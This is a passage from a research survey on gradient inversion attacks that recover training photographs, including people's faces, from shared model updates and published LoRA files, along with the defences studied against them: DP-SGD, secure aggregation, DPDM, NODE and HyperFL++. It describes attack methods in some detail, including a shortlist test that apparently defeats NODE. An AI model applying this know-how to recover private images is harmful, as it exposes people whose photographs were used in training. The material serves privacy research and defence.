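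If the updates from the true photographs are consistently closer, the distance between updates contains information about the person, and the search is probably the problem. If they are no closer, random variation outweighs the face's effect on this distance, and the attack needs a different distance measure. Valadi and colleagues propose a related test for classifiers, using decoy images, as future work.

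To find out which obstacle matters, a researcher could start with the easiest case on Stable Diffusion and add one obstacle at a time.

| Stage | What changes | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One full gradient, with known noise, timestep and caption | Almost exact faces from a small diffusion model, with a generator |
| 2 | The attacker no longer knows the noise and timestep | Almost exact faces from the same model, without exact scores |
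| 3 | The attacker sees only the LoRA gradient but knows the starting matrices | Poor reconstructions from a classifier |
| 4 | The client takes 10, 100 and then 1,000 steps | More than half of the photographs from small classifiers after 100 steps |
| 5 | The client uses AdamW and clipping | Little effect of clipping on a LoRA classifier |
| 6 | The attacker no longer knows the starting matrices | None |
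| 7 | The attacker no longer knows the caption and class images | Right person in 1% of cases (Yao) |

At each stage, the attack should start once from random noise, once from a stranger's face, and once from a slightly damaged copy of the true latent. It should run with and without the base model as a generator. The final distance between the reconstruction's update and the observed one helps to identify why the attack failed. If a search ends at a stranger's face with a distance as small as the true picture's, more than one input fits the observed update. If the distance stays much larger than the true picture's, the search got stuck.

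In the single-gradient stages, the researcher could also measure how strongly the gradient responds to small changes in the true latent. Badiya and colleagues did this for classifiers using the singular values of the matrix J, which describes how each input value affects the gradient. They counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the total squared response. If the singular values were 4, 1 and 0.1, the first direction alone would account for 94%, and changes in the other two would be hard to see in the gradient. A sharp drop in this count from stage 2 to stage 3 would point to low rank as the cause. The measure covers only small changes, so it cannot rule out a very different picture that also matches the gradient.

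The order of the stages could affect the result because the obstacles interact. For example, hidden noise may hinder reconstruction from a single gradient but have little effect after 1,000 steps. The researcher should therefore also work backwards from Yao's complete setting, revealing one unknown at a time.

Nobody appears to have run this series on Stable Diffusion or any other latent diffusion model. Huang and colleagues covered the first two stages on a small model that works on pixels, and the evidence for the next three comes from classifiers. Stage 4 is the most demanding because replaying all 1,000 steps for each adjustment would take months per face. The first three stages need only single gradients, so an ordinary research group could run them.

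## Protection by noise, clipping and aggregation

People who share model updates can change them first, usually by adding noise, or combine them with other people's updates so that no individual update is visible. Either step can make gradient matching fail. Noise added in the right way also provably limits what any attack can recover.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can affect what a training procedure releases. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

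P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Because δ is tiny, the strength of the guarantee depends mostly on ε. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, a bound that by itself guarantees almost no privacy.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a network with this guarantee. Each step goes as follows.

1. Pick each training record with probability q.
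2. Compute a separate gradient for each chosen record.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than C to length C.
4. Add the gradients up, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Update the weights with the result.

Clipping scales any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C, so with C = 1 the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits each record's influence, so that a known amount of noise can hide it. Clipping a single image's gradient does not hinder an attack that compares gradients by cosine distance, because that distance ignores length.

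The noise does not shrink with the dataset, which is a problem for small sets of photographs. With σ = 11 and C = 1, the noise added to the 1.6 million numbers in one of Yao's LoRA files would have a length of about 14,000 at every step. The clipped gradients of five photographs add up to a length of at most 5, compared with up to 50,000 for 50,000 photographs.

### A limit on every attack

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, worked out how often an attacker can reconstruct a training record despite DP-SGD. They assumed the attacker has every noisy gradient, all the other training records, and a list of n candidates for the missing one. Without the gradients, the attacker would guess right with probability 1/n. If δ is zero, the gradients can raise this to at most e^ε/n.

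For ten candidates and ε = 4, that limit is 5.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Hayes and colleagues therefore derive a tighter limit directly from the noise. The calculation is short if every record is used in every step.

1. Train for 100 steps with σ = 11, which is enough noise for ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001.
2. Over these steps, the missing record shifts the attacker's evidence by at most √100/11 = 0.91 standard deviations.
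3. A guess that would be right 10% of the time by luck corresponds to the top tenth of a normal distribution, which starts at 1.28 standard deviations.
4. After the shift, the evidence only has to exceed 1.28 − 0.91 = 0.37 standard deviations, which happens about 35% of the time.

No attack can exceed this limit. In almost the same setting, the paper's attack picked the right record 32% of the time. Epsilon alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. When each record had only a 1% chance of being included in a step, the limit fell to 20% and the attack's success rate to 15%, although ε was still 4.

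The shortlist attack computes the gradient of each candidate and picks the one that best agrees with the noisy gradients. Ordinary gradient matching, which started from random pixels and had no shortlist, began to recover handwritten digits only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and CIFAR-10 photographs only between 1,000 and 10,000. At the same ε, the shortlist attack succeeded roughly ten times as often.

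The limit covers anything an attacker can compute from the noisy gradients, including the final weights, so it also applies to attacks that use an encoder. But the necessary noise can reduce accuracy a lot. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on 500 pictures, and its accuracy was 93.9% without noise, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1.

### Noise and clipping on LoRA gradients

Badiya and colleagues tested noise and clipping against their attack on LoRA classifiers. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions from GIAS, which uses an image generator in its search.

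| Protection | Frozen positional embeddings | Trainable positional embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to length 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noise and clipping | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The stronger noise stopped the attack, while clipping alone barely affected it. Combining the two gave no further protection, probably because the clipping came after the noise and so left the direction of the noisy gradient unchanged. DP-SGD clips before adding noise. When a model was trained over many rounds with noise and clipping, its test accuracy fell as the noise increased.

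The stronger noise is still far too weak for a useful guarantee. Suppose the clean gradient has length 4. With about 3.5 million values, the noise has a length of about 187, so the cosine between the clean and the noisy gradient is only about 0.02, which gives little guidance to a search from a poor starting image. But an attacker with a shortlist can score each candidate by how far the noisy gradient extends in the direction of that candidate's gradient. The right image would score about 4, give or take 0.1, and an image with an unrelated gradient would score about 0, so the attacker would pick the right one practically every time. To match the 35% limit above in a single step, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.4.

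### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up its clients' updates without seeing any of them. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients have the values 5, 2 and 4. The first and second share the number 7, the first and third share 3, and the second and third share 10. If the earlier client in each pair adds and the later one subtracts, they send 15, 5 and −9, which add up to 11, the same total as the original values.

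- The first client sends 5 + 7 + 3 = 15.
- The second sends 2 − 7 + 10 = 5.
- The third sends 4 − 3 − 10 = −9.

Each message looks random, but their sum is 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4. Real clients do this for every number in the update.

If each client takes a single step, the sum of their updates is what one client with all the images would have sent. Secure aggregation should therefore protect images about as well as a larger batch does, and Badiya and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With trainable positional embeddings, GIAS reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.59 for four clients with one image each and 0.63 for one client with a batch of four. The SSIM was 0.247 for four clients with four images each and 0.244 for a single batch of 16.

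Four clients are very few, and a sum of updates from hundreds would be much harder to match. With several local steps, the server would also have to replay every client's training at once. Nor would it know which client a recovered image came from. But attacks that work on large batches remain a threat. The span test on text, for example, works on a sum of gradients as long as the clients' tokens together number fewer than the embedding dimension.

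Secure aggregation cannot help someone who publishes a LoRA file, because there are no other updates to hide it among. Encrypting the file would protect it in storage, but whoever runs the model has to decrypt it or compute on encrypted data. Yao cites a test in which running a diffusion model took 79 days on encrypted data and 35 seconds on unencrypted data.

### Yao's test of two private training methods

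Yao used two differentially private methods, DPDM and DPGM, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on faces, then attacked the LoRA files with the encoder. A useful defence would make the attack fail while still letting the owner generate the face with the trigger word. The table shows how often the face recogniser found the right person, and the CLIP-I of the owner's pictures.

| Method | ε | Owner's pictures, CLIP-I | Owner's pictures recognised | Attack's pictures recognised |
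|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0.88 | 99% | 99% |
| DPDM | 10 | 0.73 | 96% | 74% |
| DPDM | 2 | 0.73 | 91% | 3% |
| DPDM | 0.1 | 0.75 | 88% | 3% |
| DPGM | 10 | 0.91 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 2 | 0.92 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 0.1 | 0.79 | 97% | 71% |

DPDM at ε = 2 looks like a working defence, with recognition accuracy of 91% for the owner and 3% for the attacker. Yao rejects it because CLIP-I dropped to 0.73 and because a model fine-tuned on photographs of Elon Musk no longer produced his face, even at ε = 10. The pictures are a serious objection, but they show only one person. The CLIP-I score is a weaker objection because CLIP-I measures identity poorly, and Yao relies on recognition accuracy to show that the attack works.

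The text and the table are also inconsistent about DPGM at ε = 0.1. According to the text, this setting stops the attack and ruins the model, but the table shows success rates of 71% for the attack and 97% for the owner.

The rows for ε = 0.1 also conflict with the theory. The guarantee covers one record, but hiding a face means hiding all three to six photographs of it. For six photographs the factor becomes e^(6ε), or 1.8 at ε = 0.1. Unrelated faces pass the recogniser about 1% of the time, so no use of the weights should produce the right person more than about 2% of the time. Yet prompting the model with the trigger word succeeded 88% and 97% of the time.

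So either the recogniser accepted wrong faces or the photographs did not have this protection. Yao quotes a formula for the noise needed for a single release. If the formula were applied separately to each of 1,000 training steps, the total ε would be many times larger than 0.1. Yao does not say how the noise was set across the steps.

Yao concludes that no existing defence protects the photographs without compromising the model. The table does not establish this, because two of its rows show the pattern of a successful defence and it covers only two methods, both based on differential privacy. But recommending DPDM would be just as premature, because the numbers that favour it contradict the pictures and the theory.

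If the gap between 91% and 3% is real, it may simply be because the encoder was trained on clean LoRA files and performed poorly on noisy ones. Yao does not report retraining it on files from DPDM, which an attacker who knew about the defence could do. The privacy guarantee does not explain the gap, because at ε = 2 the factor for six photographs is over 160,000, which is too large to rule anything out.

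Differential privacy is also poorly suited to this purpose, because it limits what anyone can get out of the weights, whether or not they know the trigger word. A guarantee strong enough to hide the face from a stranger would therefore also hide it from the owner.

### Defences from late 2026

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise only once, to the finished LoRA weights. The method first repeats the fine-tuning on random resamples of the private images to measure how much the weights vary, then adds more noise in the directions that vary more. The noise limits how much the weights can improve an attacker's chance of reconstructing an image, and β measures this limit. If the attacker would succeed 1% of the time without the weights, β = 0.1 caps success at about 8%.

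They report that this preserves a subject's identity better than DP-SGD at the same level of reconstruction privacy. However, resampling one person's photographs shows how the weights depend on the choice of photographs, but little about how they depend on the person. The method could therefore hide individual pictures and still leave the face recoverable, which is a leak by Yao's definition.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026) proposes NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The noise scales with the gradient, so the cosine between the true gradient and the one sent always equals a chosen number α. This avoids a weakness of DP-SGD, whose fixed noise outweighs the small gradients late in training.

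The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make the network easier to attack. The table includes CI-Net, an attack that uses an image generator, and pruning, a defense that deletes the smallest 90% of the gradient values.

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, 2020 attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| DP-SGD, weaker noise | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
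| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

NODE loses little accuracy and stops both attacks at α = 0.1. But the paper's theorem that it has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD cannot be right, because the noise depends on the private gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and α is 0.2. NODE might send (−16.6, 18.7). An attacker who knows α can check that (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.2 with this vector, while a wrong candidate such as (4, 3) has a cosine of −0.08. The true gradient always passes this test and a wrong one almost never does, so if the gradient comes from a single image, an attacker can pick that image out of a shortlist of candidates. For a batch, the attacker would also have to know or guess the other images. None of the five attacks in the paper's experiments uses this test.

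*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence, HyperFL++. Each client has a second network, a hypernetwork, that turns a private list of numbers into the weights of the client's feature extractor. The client sends only the hypernetwork's weights and keeps the private numbers and the final classification layer. The server therefore lacks the weights it needs to compute a dummy gradient, so it cannot run the usual attack.

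They report strong protection with accuracy close to that of ordinary federated averaging. An attacker might still search for the private numbers together with the image, as Scheliga and colleagues did to bypass dropout.

### Why a failed attack does not show that sharing is safe

A failed attack shows only that one method did not recover the data. On the undefended LoRA files, matching produced the right person 1% of the time and Yao's encoder 99%. Someone who had tested only matching would have concluded that the files were safe. The same mistake is possible with pruning in the NODE experiments, where the 2020 attack produces only noise but CI-Net still reaches an SSIM of 0.85.

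Testing a defence against more attacks helps, especially attacks designed with that defence in mind, but a later attack may still succeed. The risk is greater for published weights, because their owner cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. A proof like that of Hayes and colleagues also covers future attacks, but only for the noise and the number of records it assumes. For a handful of photographs of one face, noise strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee would also keep the model from learning the face.
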